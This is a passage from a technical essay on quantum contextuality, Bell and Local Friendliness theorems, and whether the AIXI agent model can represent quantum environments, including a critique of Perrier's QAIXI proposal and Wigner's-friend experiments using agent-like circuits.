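The Kochen–Specker theorem does not require systems to be far apart. Its clearest illustration is the Peres–Mermin square, a table of nine measurements on two qubits, each with the result +1 or −1. Z is the 0/1 measurement, with +1 for outcome 0 and −1 for outcome 1. X is the plus/minus measurement, with +1 for "plus", and Y is a third measurement. For an electron, X, Y and Z measure spin along three perpendicular axes. Z₁ means Z on the first qubit. Z₁Z₂ is a joint measurement that reveals only whether the two Z results agree (+1) or differ (−1).

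| | | | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| X₂ | X₁ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Z₁X₂ | X₁Z₂ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Product of the column: +1 | +1 | −1 | |

The three measurements in any row or column are compatible, which means that an experimenter can make them one after another, in any order, without one changing the results of the others. Quantum mechanics represents measurements by matrices, and two measurements are compatible when their matrices give the same product in either order. Z and X disturb each other on a single qubit, where ZX = −XZ. Z₁Z₂ and X₁X₂ are compatible because reversing their order produces one minus sign for each qubit, and the two signs cancel.

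The same matrices determine the products. Since ZX equals iY, where i is the square root of −1, multiplying Z₁Z₂ by X₁X₂ gives (iY₁)(iY₂) = −Y₁Y₂. Multiplying this by Y₁Y₂ gives −1, because Y squared is 1. So the three results in the last column multiply to −1 whatever state the qubits are in. A similar calculation gives +1 for each other column and each row.

If each of the nine measurements revealed a value that was already there, the product of all nine values would have to be +1 when calculated from the three row products and −1 when calculated from the three column products, so no such values exist. Kleinmann, Gühne and colleagues (2010), in *Memory cost of quantum contextuality*, make this contradiction testable by adding the averages of the six products, with a minus sign for the last column. Pre-existing values allow a total of at most 4, while quantum mechanics predicts 6. They report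 good agreement with the quantum prediction in experiments on trapped ions, photons and nuclear spins.

The argument assumes that each observable, such as Z₁Z₂, has the same value whether an experimenter measures it with the others in its row or with the others in its column. Physicists call the observables measured with it its context. The theorem allows results that depend on the context, which is why people describe quantum mechanics as contextual.

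### The quantum rule as an AIXI environment

To illustrate the claim about Bell's theorem, Perrier imagines an agent with two distant parts that plays the CHSH game. An action names both settings, a percept contains both results, and the reward is 1 for a win. With the measurements above, quantum mechanics gives the probabilities

P(a, b | x, y) = ¼ (1 + (−1)^(a⊕b⊕xy) / √2).

The exponent is 0 for a win and 1 for a loss. Two of the four answer pairs win, so the probability of winning is 2 × ¼ × (1 + 1/√2), or 85.4%.

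A short program can generate such percepts. It tosses a fair coin for a, then sets b to a ⊕ xy with probability (1 + 1/√2)/2 and to the opposite value otherwise. To get this probability exactly, the program compares random bits with the probability's binary digits, computing as many digits as it needs. The percept depends only on the current action. This environment is computable, so AIXI's mixture contains it with a positive weight. The mixture even contains the Popescu–Rohrlich box, which is simpler to program because its winning probability is 1.

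Perrier writes in the paper's main text that AIXI gives zero mass to every "Bell-violating local hypothesis". This is true, but only because no such hypotheses exist. In the appendix, Perrier makes the stronger claim that AIXI's environments are local "by their classical nature", so AIXI would give zero probability to seeing a Bell violation. But a classical computer that calculates a and b can read both x and y first. The 75% limit applies only to a pair of computers that each have access to only one setting, and nothing in AIXI's definition divides an environment in that way.

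Bayes' rule would also lead AIXI to the quantum rule fairly quickly. Take a local rival that wins with probability 3/4 for every pair of settings, and suppose the four pairs come up equally often. On average, each round then shifts the balance of weights towards the quantum rule by

0.854 × log₂(0.854/0.75) + 0.146 × log₂(0.146/0.25) ≈ 0.046 bits.

If the quantum program is 100 bits longer than its rival, its posterior weight catches up after about 2,200 rounds, provided someone varies the settings. All four pairs of settings are equally rewarding, so an AIXI that chose them itself might always choose the same pair and never see the evidence. In Perrier's example, the bits x and y can come from an outside prompter, which avoids this problem.

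Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are separate agents, each with its own history. Summing the formula over b gives a probability of 1/2 for each value of a, whatever x and y are, so Alice's results look like tosses of a fair coin. She can see the correlation once she receives Bob's settings and results as further percepts. The probabilities of these percepts given her own record are again computable.

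The 75% limit does apply to anyone trying to produce the correlations with ordinary computers. Two distant computers without entangled qubits or a fast enough connection will do worse than the quantum players, however accurately each one models quantum mechanics. AIXI has the different task of predicting what the qubits will do.

### Contextual results and the choice of action

The CHSH rule is a special case. Let ρ be the density operator of any finite quantum system. For every action a and result e there is an operation M(e|a), which turns the matrix before the measurement into the one after it and scales it by the probability of the result. The probability of a series of results is

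ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Tr[ M(eₜ|aₜ) … M(e₁|a₁) ρ ],

with the operations applied from right to left. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If a program can compute the entries of ρ and of the operations, it can compute this number by multiplying matrices.

The Peres–Mermin square requires even less. Kleinmann and colleagues construct a machine with three internal states that always gives the right product for every row and column. In the table below, "+ → 2" means that the machine returns +1 and moves to state 2. If an entry has no arrow, the machine stays in its current state.

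| State | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₁Z₂ | X₂ | X₁ | X₁X₂ | Z₁X₂ | X₁Z₂ | Y₁Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + → 2 | + | + | + → 3 | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + → 1 | + | − | + | − | − | − → 3 | + |
| 3 | + | − | − | + → 1 | + | + | − → 2 | − | + |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1 and the last column is measured in the order bottom, top, middle. Y₁Y₂ gives +1, Z₁Z₂ gives +1 and moves the machine to state 2, and X₁X₂ then gives −1. The product is −1, as required. If X₁X₂ had been measured first, it would have given +1. The theorem does not rule out this machine because its result for a measurement can depend on earlier measurements.

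This machine matches only some quantum predictions. For example, an experimenter who measures Z₂, then Z₁Z₂ and X₁Z₂, and then Z₂ again should get the same value for Z₂ both times, because the measurements in between are compatible with it. The three-state machine can fail this test, and Kleinmann and colleagues show that passing it as well takes four states, or two bits of memory. Trandafir, Kelleher and Cabello (2025) prove in *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* that a machine needs at least six states, or about 2.58 bits, to handle all 15 measurements that can be built from X, Y and Z on two qubits. Two qubits can store and return at most two bits of ordinary information, so a classical machine that imitates them needs more memory than anyone could read out of the qubits.

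*Optimal Classical Simulation of State-Independent Quantum Contextuality* (2017) states that classical simulations need faster-than-light communication to reproduce Bell correlations and memory to reproduce contextual results. Both requirements are serious problems for a physicist. Trandafir and colleagues point out that the memory would have to be inside the measured system, because the predictions hold even if the experimenter uses a new device every time. AIXI's definition of an environment already allows both, because environments have no spatial distances and their percepts may depend on the whole history. A program can also reproduce the exact probabilities by storing the current density operator and updating it after each measurement.

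Perrier nevertheless uses the Kochen–Specker theorem to derive a corollary that no quantum Turing machine can predict such measurements with a compatible set of yes/no tests for each series of actions. The proof considers one series of actions that measures every member of a Kochen–Specker set at the final cycle. But such a set always contains incompatible measurements, which cannot all be made at once. If an agent makes them one after another, they disturb each other, and the results no longer have to satisfy the conditions that lead to the contradiction. AIXI needs one probability distribution for each series of actions, which quantum mechanics gives. The theorem rules out a single list of values for all series at once, but AIXI's formula does not require one.

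### Later measurements and single copies

Two further objections in Perrier's paper concern learning. One is that contextuality makes the probabilities depend on "the entire future instrument sequence", so the history alone is not enough for an update. If this were true, AIXI's class would exclude quantum environments, because it requires that percepts never depend on later actions.

Quantum mechanics itself meets this condition. A 0/1 measurement of a qubit in the state |+⟩ gives 0 with probability 1/2. If a plus/minus measurement follows, the results "0, then plus" and "0, then minus" each have probability 1/4, so the total probability of 0 is still 1/2. This holds generally because the operations for all possible results of a measurement together preserve the trace, so summing over the later results removes the later measurement from the formula. Earlier measurements and those made in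 the same cycle can change the probabilities of a result, but AIXI's environments allow for this, as they do for the effects of question order in a survey.

The other objection comes from the no-cloning theorem, which states that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Perrier argues that evaluating the likelihood of a result requires fresh copies of the pre-measurement state, so each update uses up the evidence it needs. But a likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the recorded result, and the agent calculates it from the hypothesis, without needing copies of the state.

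For example, suppose that a source emits either qubits in the state |+⟩ or qubits prepared as |0⟩ or |1⟩ by a coin toss, and that the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. It makes a plus/minus measurement on one qubit and gets "plus". This result has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 2/3. If the next qubit also gives "plus", it rises to 4/5, without the agent needing a second copy of either qubit.

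No-cloning limits what an agent can learn from one system. The agent cannot measure a qubit, restore the earlier state and then try an incompatible measurement. To characterise an unknown state of n qubits completely, it generally needs a number of fresh preparations that grows exponentially with n. Perrier is right that this can make learning slow, and grants that the effect may be small if further copies take almost no resources to prepare. But the contrast with AIXI is smaller than Perrier suggests. AIXI also cannot rerun its environment to see what a different action would have brought. It can reread its record as often as it likes, but so can an agent in a quantum world, because measurement results are ordinary data.

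### What happens to pre-existing values

AIXI's formula doesn't require the world to have definite properties that percepts reveal, and the two theorems make this picture hard to maintain. A deterministic program for the CHSH game specifies a pair of answers for each pair of settings in each round. If Alice's answers depended only on x and Bob's only on y, the average success over the four pairs of settings would be at most 75%. So a program that fits the quantum record for every choice of settings cannot be a list of properties that each particle carries.

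*Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) gives a related result. Suppose Alice always answers 0 to question 0, and neither player can use the game to send a message. Then the players can win at most 75% of rounds, even with devices stronger than quantum mechanics allows. Winning more often requires some unpredictability in the answers.

Bendersky and colleagues (2017) go further in *Nonsignaling Deterministic Models for Nonlocal Correlations have to be Uncomputable*. If a deterministic algorithm produces all the results of a Bell experiment, at least one side's results must depend on the setting at the other side. They prove that experimenters on the two sides could use this hidden influence to send messages, knowing only an upper bound on the algorithm's running time. So if the world is deterministic underneath but never allows such messages, no algorithm of this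 kind generates its results.

If so, AIXI could not represent the underlying process, but it could still predict as well as a physicist who uses quantum mechanics, because the probabilities are computable even if the individual results are not. In the version of the formula that uses deterministic programs, a weighted collection of them replaces the quantum rule. Alice and Bob could use any one of these programs to send messages if they knew it was the true one, but they cannot use the weighted average to do so.

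### Quantum AIXI

Perrier's alternative, QAIXI, treats the agent and the environment as quantum systems with a joint density operator. They may be entangled, although most of the paper's derivations assume they are not. An action is an operation on the environment or on the joint system. It can be a reversible change, such as rotating a qubit, or a measurement, which has one operation for each possible result, as in the formula for ν above. The result of the measurement becomes the observation. A classical calculation then determines the reward from the observation and possibly the agent's earlier internal state, and the agent updates that state.

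The candidate environments are those that a quantum Turing machine can generate. Such a machine is an idealised quantum computer that can run any quantum program. The quantum Kolmogorov complexity K_Q(Q) of an environment Q is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal quantum Turing machine produce Q to within a fixed error ε. The definition allows an error because quantum states vary continuously, and finite programs cannot produce all of them exactly. Perrier assumes that changing the universal machine alters K_Q by at most a constant, as it does for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, but describes the proof as technically subtler in the quantum case. Programs are strings of ordinary bits in the formal definition but strings of qubits in the paper's list of limitations, so the definition is not quite settled.

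The counterpart of AIXI's mixture is

Ξ(a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−K_Q(Q) · ρ_Q(a₁…aₘ),

where the sum runs over all candidate environments and ρ_Q(a₁…aₘ) is the state in which Q leaves the environment after these actions. A density operator has trace 1. The trace of Ξ can be smaller, which makes it a semi-density operator, and *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* introduces operators of this kind as the quantum analogue of semimeasures. A universal one also exists. According to *Upper bound by Kolmogorov complexity for the probability in computable POVM measurement*, it is at least as large as any lower semicomputable semi-density matrix multiplied by some positive constant. The universal mixture ξ has the same property among AIXI's environments.

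After each result, QAIXI applies the corresponding measurement operation to Ξ and divides by the trace. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, accounting for how the measurement will change the environment. If all the measurements are compatible and share a common set of basis states, the density operators reduce to ordinary probability distributions and QAIXI reduces to AIXI.

The definition also contains evidence against the claim that AIXI cannot represent quantum environments. To weigh its hypotheses, QAIXI uses what Perrier calls the classical probability distribution from measuring Q. If a quantum program of ordinary bits specifies Q, then the same program, together with a classical simulator of the universal quantum machine, computes this distribution. The classical description is therefore longer than the quantum one by at most the length c of the simulator. AIXI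 gives every possible record at least 2^−c times the probability that QAIXI gives it, and over a whole lifetime QAIXI's advantage in prediction is at most c bits. (Strictly, this holds for the environment that the program actually produces, which may differ from Q by the error ε.)

Perrier also states a convergence theorem, which would make QAIXI's belief Ξ approach the true state of the environment. After t cycles, their expected relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two states, would be at most

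(K_Q(Q*) · ln 2 + ln(1 + g)) / t,

where Q* is the true environment and g is the total weight of all the others divided by the weight of Q*. The theorem has three conditions. The environment's state must not change too much on average, each measurement must be informative enough to tell different states apart, and K_Q(Q*) and g must be finite. The paper offers a sketch of the proof and says that proving convergence "is an open question".

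The sketch has a serious gap. The appendix argues that the expected difference after t cycles is no larger than the initial difference, and then divides this upper bound by t without dividing the other side. A belief that never improved would satisfy the first inequality and violate the second. The conditions also need revision. One requires the average change of the state to stay below some positive number δ, but the distance used to measure that change can never exceed 2, so every environment meets the condition with δ = 2. The requirement for informative measurements, however, is very strong, because an agent that maximises reward may have no reason to make them.

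The part of the theorem about predicting percepts needs no new proof. QAIXI's mixture gives the true distribution a positive weight, so the classical convergence theorem applies. That theorem doesn't require independent percepts, so it holds even if Bell correlations make percepts depend on each other, which Perrier worries would break the proof. Leike states it for Solomonoff's predictor and every computable probability measure, however the symbols depend on each other. But the agent cannot in general learn the environment's quantum state, since an agent that never measures some part of its environment gets no information about that part.

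### Where the numbers might not be computable

AIXI can represent a quantum environment only if the probabilities are computable. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), a defence of Solomonoff induction as a theory for the physical world, gives two reasons to expect this. A finite quantum system has a finite density matrix, and a universal quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies.

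The second reason is the better one, because a finite matrix can still contain numbers that no program can compute. The angle of a magnet in a laboratory is a real number, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. The simulation argument also works only if the laws and the initial state have computable descriptions, or at least good computable approximations.

Fixed uncomputable numbers would do little harm. Suppose a source emits qubits that give the result 1 with an uncomputable probability r. AIXI's class then excludes the exact rule, but it contains Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts a 1 with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k ones in n trials. This estimate approaches r. The total prediction loss has no fixed limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of n, so the average loss per trial still goes to zero. Leike likewise notes that Solomonoff induction may converge for some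 incomputable measures, and does not count its weaker performance on coins with arbitrary bias as a failure. A world in which a new uncomputable number mattered in every cycle would be a real problem for AIXI, but neither Bell's theorem nor the Kochen–Specker theorem gives any reason to think that we live in one.

Computability also doesn't make planning easy. In a partially observable Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions without seeing the underlying state directly. In the classical version, an algorithm can decide whether some policy is certain to reach a given goal state, because it only has to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many combinations. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) proves that no algorithm can decide this in general for the quantum version, where amplitudes can cancel and their exact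 values therefore matter. The result concerns policies with unlimited time. Quantum environments still belong to AIXI's class, because the probability of every finite record remains computable. AIXI is itself incomputable, so its definition doesn't depend on having an algorithm for planning.

### The cost of simulation

Quantum environments are harder for practical approximations of AIXI than for AIXI itself. A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits. AIXI weights programs by length, regardless of running time, so a short program that multiplies enormous matrices still gets a large weight. An approximation such as AIXItl, which limits the running time per cycle, may have to exclude that program.

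Perrier's example is boson sampling. An experimenter sends identical photons through a network of mirrors and beam splitters and records where they come out. The probability of each pattern depends on the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant but without the minus signs. A quantum device can produce a sample in time polynomial in the size of the network. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no classical computer can do this efficiently to high accuracy. Perrier concludes that a polynomial-time classical agent could not approximate the best possible value in such an environment. This conclusion depends on the rewards, because an agent that receives the same reward for every pattern doesn't need to predict them.

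Other quantum environments are easy to simulate. If entanglement between the parts of a system stays low, a computer can store the state as a chain of small matrices instead of one huge list of amplitudes. Perrier expects a classical agent with polynomial resources to come close to QAIXI's performance in such environments. So the practical advantage of a quantum agent depends on the environment and on how much of its quantum behaviour affects the reward.

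### Agents with quantum memory

So far, every percept has been a classical symbol. An agent with a quantum memory could also store a qubit unmeasured until another arrives, then measure both together. A joint measurement can reveal more than separate measurements on the same number of qubits.

Suppose an agent wants to know how far the averages of X, Y and Z are from zero for an unknown qubit state. If it measures one qubit at a time, measuring any one of these disturbs the other two. But the products in the last column of the Peres–Mermin square, Z₁Z₂, X₁X₂ and Y₁Y₂, are compatible, so an agent that holds two qubits in the same state can measure all three on the same pair. The average of Z₁Z₂ over many pairs is the square of the average of Z, and the same goes for X and Y. For n qubits there are 4ⁿ products of this kind, and a joint measurement on two copies gives information about all of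 them at once.

According to Perrier, *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang et al., 2022) shows that quantum machines could in principle learn from exponentially fewer experiments than classical ones. This is a stronger reason for interest in quantum agents than Bell's theorem, because it concerns how many interactions an agent needs, and more computing power cannot make up for missing data.

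AIXI is not necessarily excluded from experiments that require quantum memory. Perrier and Bennett describe a classical agent as one that can prepare quantum states and read measurement results but never stores qubits. If the laboratory has a quantum memory, such an agent can operate it with ordinary instructions to store a qubit, keep it until the next one arrives, and measure the two together. The instructions are actions, the results are percepts, and the formula for ν covers the whole arrangement. A classical agent without access to such a device would need far more experiments. The physics is the same whether we count the device as the agent's memory or as part of its environment, but we would call the agent QAIXI in the first case and AIXI in the second.

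## Is there one history on which all observers agree?

Quantum mechanics conflicts with our usual picture of an agent's record as an excerpt from a larger history that would have been the same if nobody had written it down, and on which all careful observers would agree. The picture already fails for one observer who makes two measurements, and the problem is more serious when one observer can measure another.

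### Measuring without looking

A qubit in the state |0⟩ always gives 0 in a 0/1 measurement, but it gives 0 only half the time if the experimenter makes a plus/minus measurement first. The two measurements together have four possible records, "plus, 0", "plus, 1", "minus, 0" and "minus, 1", each with probability 1/4. If the experimenter never looks at the plus/minus result, adding the probabilities of the two records that end in 0 gives the correct probability of 0, which is 1/2. That sum is wrong for the experiment without the plus/minus measurement, where the probability of 0 is 1.

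With weather records, such sums always work. If we take the probabilities for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and add them up over Tuesday's weather, we get the probabilities for Monday and Wednesday. Andrey Kolmogorov's extension theorem shows that if the probabilities for all finite sets of times fit together in this way, and meet a minor technical condition, then a single underlying process generates all of them. The theorem lets mathematicians speak of the continuous path of a pollen grain in water, although we can check its position only finitely many times.

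Milz, Sakuldee and colleagues (2017), in *Kolmogorov extension theorem for (quantum) causal modelling and general probabilistic theories*, explain why the condition fails for quantum measurements. In a classical process, measuring something without looking at the result has the same effect as doing nothing. In quantum mechanics it generally doesn't, because the measurement changes the state even if nobody reads the result.

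The failure also occurs outside quantum mechanics. Milz and colleagues describe a pharmacologist who gives patients a drug whenever a certain symptom appears. Three days of data from this trial don't tell her what would have happened without any drugs on the second day. Milz and colleagues repair the theorem by describing a process with a rule that gives the probabilities of the results for every choice of interventions, including "do nothing". To leave out a time, they insert "do nothing" there instead of summing over the results. If the rules for different sets of times agree when times are left out this way, a single underlying process again exists. This holds in any probabilistic theory with interventions.

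AIXI's environments already have nearly this form. Measuring and not measuring are different actions, so an environment ν can give 0 a probability of 1 after "wait" and 1/2 after a plus/minus measurement. When AIXI plans, it sums over percepts, but only over the possible results of actions in the plan. Perrier writes that histories in a quantum setting must take account of the choice of measurement. AIXI's history already does, because it contains actions as well as percepts. The example rules out a history of the qubit itself, in which the qubit has a plus or minus value in the middle whether or not anyone measured it.

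### Wigner's friend

Results that somebody did record seem safer. The physicist Eugene Wigner cast doubt on them in 1961 with a thought experiment, which Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, set out in roughly these steps:

1. Wigner's friend, in a sealed laboratory, makes a 0/1 measurement on a qubit in the state |+⟩. According to the textbook rule for measurements, she gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the qubit is then in |0⟩ or |1⟩.
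2. Wigner, outside, applies the textbook rule for isolated systems to the whole laboratory. A qubit in |0⟩ would have left the friend in a state |saw 0⟩, and a qubit in |1⟩ would have left her in |saw 1⟩. Since the qubit was in a superposition of both, the laboratory is now in the entangled state (|saw 0⟩|0⟩ + |saw 1⟩|1⟩)/√2.
3. Wigner measures whether the laboratory is in exactly this state. If his description is right, the answer is always yes. If the friend's measurement had left the laboratory in either |saw 0⟩|0⟩ or |saw 1⟩|1⟩, the answer would be yes only half the time.

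Wigner's measurement of the laboratory, like a plus/minus measurement of a qubit, can distinguish a superposition from an unknown choice between two alternatives. Proietti, Pickston and colleagues (2019) point out in *Experimental test of local observer-independence* that the friend can even send out a note saying she has seen a definite result, without saying which, and this doesn't change her description or Wigner's.

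The two descriptions conflict only if quantum mechanics applies to things as large as the friend and her measurement causes collapse, a physical change of state that holds for everyone. Wigner concluded that collapse must happen before the superposition reaches an observer. Someone who denies that collapse is a physical event also avoids the contradiction, but still has to say whether the friend's result is a fact for Wigner.

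### Four agents and a contradiction

Frauchiger and Renner (2016), in *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent*, turned the puzzle into a proof that no theory can meet three conditions:

- It forbids every result that quantum mechanics forbids, even if the measured system contains an experimenter.
- Each measurement has only one result.
- Its statements remain consistent when it combines the viewpoints of different experimenters.

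The argument involves two friends, F₁ and F₂, in separate laboratories, and two outside observers, W₁ and W₂. F₁ measures a "quantum coin" that gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads she sends F₂ a qubit in the state |0⟩, and after tails one in the state |+⟩. F₂ makes a 0/1 measurement on it. From outside, the two laboratories are then in the state

(|heads, 0⟩ + |tails, 0⟩ + |tails, 1⟩)/√3.

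Now W₁ makes a plus/minus measurement on the whole of F₁'s laboratory, where "plus" stands for (|heads⟩ + |tails⟩)/√2 and "minus" for (|heads⟩ − |tails⟩)/√2. W₂ does the same to F₂'s laboratory. Suppose W₁ gets "minus". He can reason as follows:

- The terms |heads, 0⟩ and |tails, 0⟩ cancel when the result is "minus", so F₂ must have found 1.
- F₂ knows that heads would have brought her a qubit in |0⟩, so if she found 1, the coin showed tails.
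- If F₁ saw tails, she sent a qubit in |+⟩, which puts F₂'s laboratory in the "plus" state, so W₂ is certain to get "plus".

But W₁ gets "minus" in one run out of six, and in half of these runs W₂ also gets "minus". *Epistemic Horizons* (2020) describes the argument as a version of Hardy's paradox, an older puzzle about entangled pairs, with Wigner's friends added.

The 2016 version of Frauchiger and Renner's paper concluded that single-world interpretations of quantum theory are inconsistent. The 2018 version, *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, concludes that quantum theory does not extend to complex systems such as its own users, "at least not in a straightforward manner". *Wigner and his many friends* (2019) traces how the claim became more moderate.

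The more cautious conclusion is better. *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself* points to a hidden assumption that the outside observers may ignore any collapse caused by the friends' measurements. But F₁ reasons as if only the "tails" part of the state mattered. Her forecast would be reliable if W₁ simply read her record, because "tails" would then never occur together with a "minus" for W₂. But W₁'s actual measurement mixes heads and tails again, so the contradiction appears only when W₁ relies on a forecast that his own measurement has made unreliable.

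### The Local Friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues give a stronger argument, which doesn't require the observers to reason about each other. It rests on three assumptions, which they call Local Friendliness:

- Absoluteness of observed events: a result that somebody observes is a single fact, and not a fact only relative to someone.
- No superdeterminism: free choices are independent of everything that happened before them.
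- Locality: a free choice does not change the probability of an event too far away for light to reach it in time.

The simplest version adds one friend to the CHSH game, in which Alice and Bob try to give the same answer unless both questions are 1. Charlie, the friend, is in a sealed laboratory and first makes a 0/1 measurement on Alice's half of the entangled pair, with result c. If Alice's question is 0, she asks Charlie for his result and gives it as her answer. If her question is 1, she undoes his measurement and then makes a plus/minus measurement on the qubit. *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) describes the undoing as exactly reversing the original interaction, which resets the laboratory and erases Charlie's record.

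If observed events are absolute, c exists in every round, including those in which Alice later erases it. Without superdeterminism, c doesn't depend on the questions, so Alice's answer to question 0 is settled before she receives a question. For the players to win every round in which she gets question 0, Bob has to answer c to both of his questions. When Alice gets question 1, she needs to answer c if Bob's question is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. By locality, her answer can't depend on his question, so she is right half the time, and the players win 75% of all rounds. Other strategies do no better. Quantum mechanics predicts 85.4%, as in the ordinary game, because asking Charlie is equivalent to a direct 0/1 measurement, and undoing his measurement restores the pair.

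Bell's theorem needs more than these assumptions. A physicist can respond to it by denying that anything in the past settled the result on one side, or by saying that "unperformed experiments have no results", a phrase of Asher Peres quoted by Bong and colleagues. This doesn't help here, since Charlie performed his experiment. With three measurements on each side instead of two, some correlations violate Bell's limits but are still compatible with Local Friendliness. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) gives the Local Friendliness theorem the same standing as Bell's, because it is precise, independent of any particular theory and testable in principle.

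### Photons in the role of the friend

Proietti and colleagues ran a first test with six photons. One source sent a pair of entangled photons to two "friends", each of which was an entangled pair from another source. In each friend, one photon interacted with the incoming photon and went to a detector, which signalled that the measurement had worked. The other photon stored the result in its polarisation. Alice and Bob each then either read one friend's memory photon or measured it jointly with the incoming photon. The team detected all six photons together 1,794 times in 360 hours. S was 2.416 ± 0.075, more than five standard deviations above the limit of 2, which corresponds to winning the game about 80% of the time.

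The inequality in this test, due to the physicist Časlav Brukner, rests on an assumption that gives definite values even to measurements nobody makes in a given run. Bong and colleagues object that one can reject this assumption, as in other Bell tests, so they tested their own inequalities with simpler friends. In their apparatus, a crystal sends a photon along one of two paths depending on its polarisation, and the path acts as the friend's record. Inserting a mirror reveals the path; otherwise the paths recombine and the record disappears. The team also varied the quality of the entanglement, measured from 0 to 1. At 0.80 the results violated a Bell inequality but none of the Local Friendliness inequalities, and from 0.87 upwards they violated Local Friendliness too.

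Both experiments left the usual loopholes of Bell tests open, but the main objection is to treating photons as the friends. *The Completeness of Quantum Mechanics* (2019) says of the six-photon experiment that photons do not experience anything, let alone conflicting realities. *Are Events Absolute?* (2025) also considers such experiments inconclusive, because it is doubtful that an interaction with a photon amounts to a measurement.

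Proietti and colleagues define an observer as any physical system that extracts information from another and stores it. They reply to critics that quantum mechanics doesn't distinguish between small and large records, so a stricter definition will typically require new physics. *Stable Facts, Relative Facts* (2020) adds that if photons don't produce facts, somebody has to say which systems do. These replies challenge the critics to say what counts as an observer, but they don't show that a light path is one. The data support the conclusion of Bong and colleagues that either Local Friendliness is false or this kind of system is not an observer.

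### An artificial intelligence as the friend

A better experiment needs a friend whom everybody accepts as an observer but whose measurement someone can undo. A human meets only the first requirement. In 2023, Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed using a human-level artificial intelligence. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes it as a program that would run reversibly on a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. The program would receive half of an entangled pair, measure it and form a belief about the result. The experimenters would then either ask for the result or run the whole computation backwards, until the program was in its initial state and had no memory of the measurement. They would have to isolate the computer so well that no trace of the result escaped.

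In the newest tests, very simple programs take the place of this friend. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) built four such programs as circuits of a few qubits and ran them on an IBM quantum processor. Each circuit records a measurement result, and three of the four use it to choose an action. The most elaborate circuit bets on the result of a second measurement, which is 1 with probability 1/4 if the first result was 0 and with probability 3/4 if the first result was 1. The rules of the game set these probabilities as the minimum stakes, and the circuit bets exactly those amounts.

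| Agent | What it does after recording Charlie's result | Excess of S over 2 (quantum maximum 0.828) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Switches another qubit on or leaves it off | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing | Predicts the result of a second measurement | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Always-3/4 | Stakes 3/4 regardless of the result | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
| Betting | Stakes 1/4 after 0 and 3/4 after 1 | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

All four agents exceed the limit. The excess shrinks as the agents become more complex, but the hardware also becomes less accurate, because longer circuits take more operations to run and reverse. Laux and Cavalcanti say that they cannot separate the two effects with their data. They estimate that errors in reading Charlie's record could raise the limit by less than 0.1, which is too little to remove any of the four violations.

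The experiment is far from conclusive. "Alice" and "Bob" are parts of one chip, which also generates their questions, but they would need to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to rule out signals between them. The experimenters worked out the betting agent's strategy in advance, so the agent doesn't calculate any probabilities. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) takes a different approach, which Laux and Cavalcanti describe as increasing the friend's "branch factor", a measure of how observer-like it is. They expect a human-level program to have a very large branch factor, and consider today's quantum computers far too weak to run one.

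Laux and Cavalcanti define an agent as a function from everything it has perceived to an action, which the theory of AIXI calls a policy. By this definition, the betting circuit is an agent with a history. A critic can accept this and still deny that the circuit observes anything, but would then need a criterion for observers that AIXI's theory doesn't supply.

### What each interpretation gives up

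Collapse theories treat quantum mechanics as inexact at large scales and change its equations so that superpositions of large, visibly different states do not last. The friend's result is then a fact for everybody, and a test with a real observer would not violate the Local Friendliness inequalities. The photon experiments do not count against these theories, which predict no collapse for so few particles.

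In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and a wave that obeys the usual quantum equations guides them. Every measurement has one result, but a choice in one place can instantly influence particles elsewhere, so the theory is not local. Frauchiger and Renner claimed in 2016 that it also contradicts itself. A Bohmian can answer that F₁'s forecast is false in some runs, because the "heads" part of the wave still exists after she has seen tails, and W₁'s measurement lets it affect the particles again. Agents then can't trust the textbook rule for their own measurements if somebody is going to measure the agents themselves.

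The many-worlds interpretation treats both parts of the friend's superposition as equally real. *A No-Go Theorem for Observer-Independent Facts* gives it as an example of a theory that drops the assumption that a measurement has a single result. One version of the friend has seen 0 and another has seen 1, which raises the question of who is the original friend.

Relational quantum mechanics and QBism also reject the absoluteness of observed events, without positing other worlds. In relational quantum mechanics, a result is a fact relative to the systems that interacted, which may be as small as a photon. The friend's result is a fact for her but not yet for Wigner. In QBism, a quantum state expresses one agent's expectations about its own future experiences, so Wigner's entangled state does not describe what happened to his friend. Proietti and colleagues note that anyone who takes such a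 view has to accept that observers may disagree irreconcilably about what happened in an experiment. A physicist could instead give up the assumption of free choice, but Bong and colleagues know of no theory that does this and reproduces all quantum predictions.

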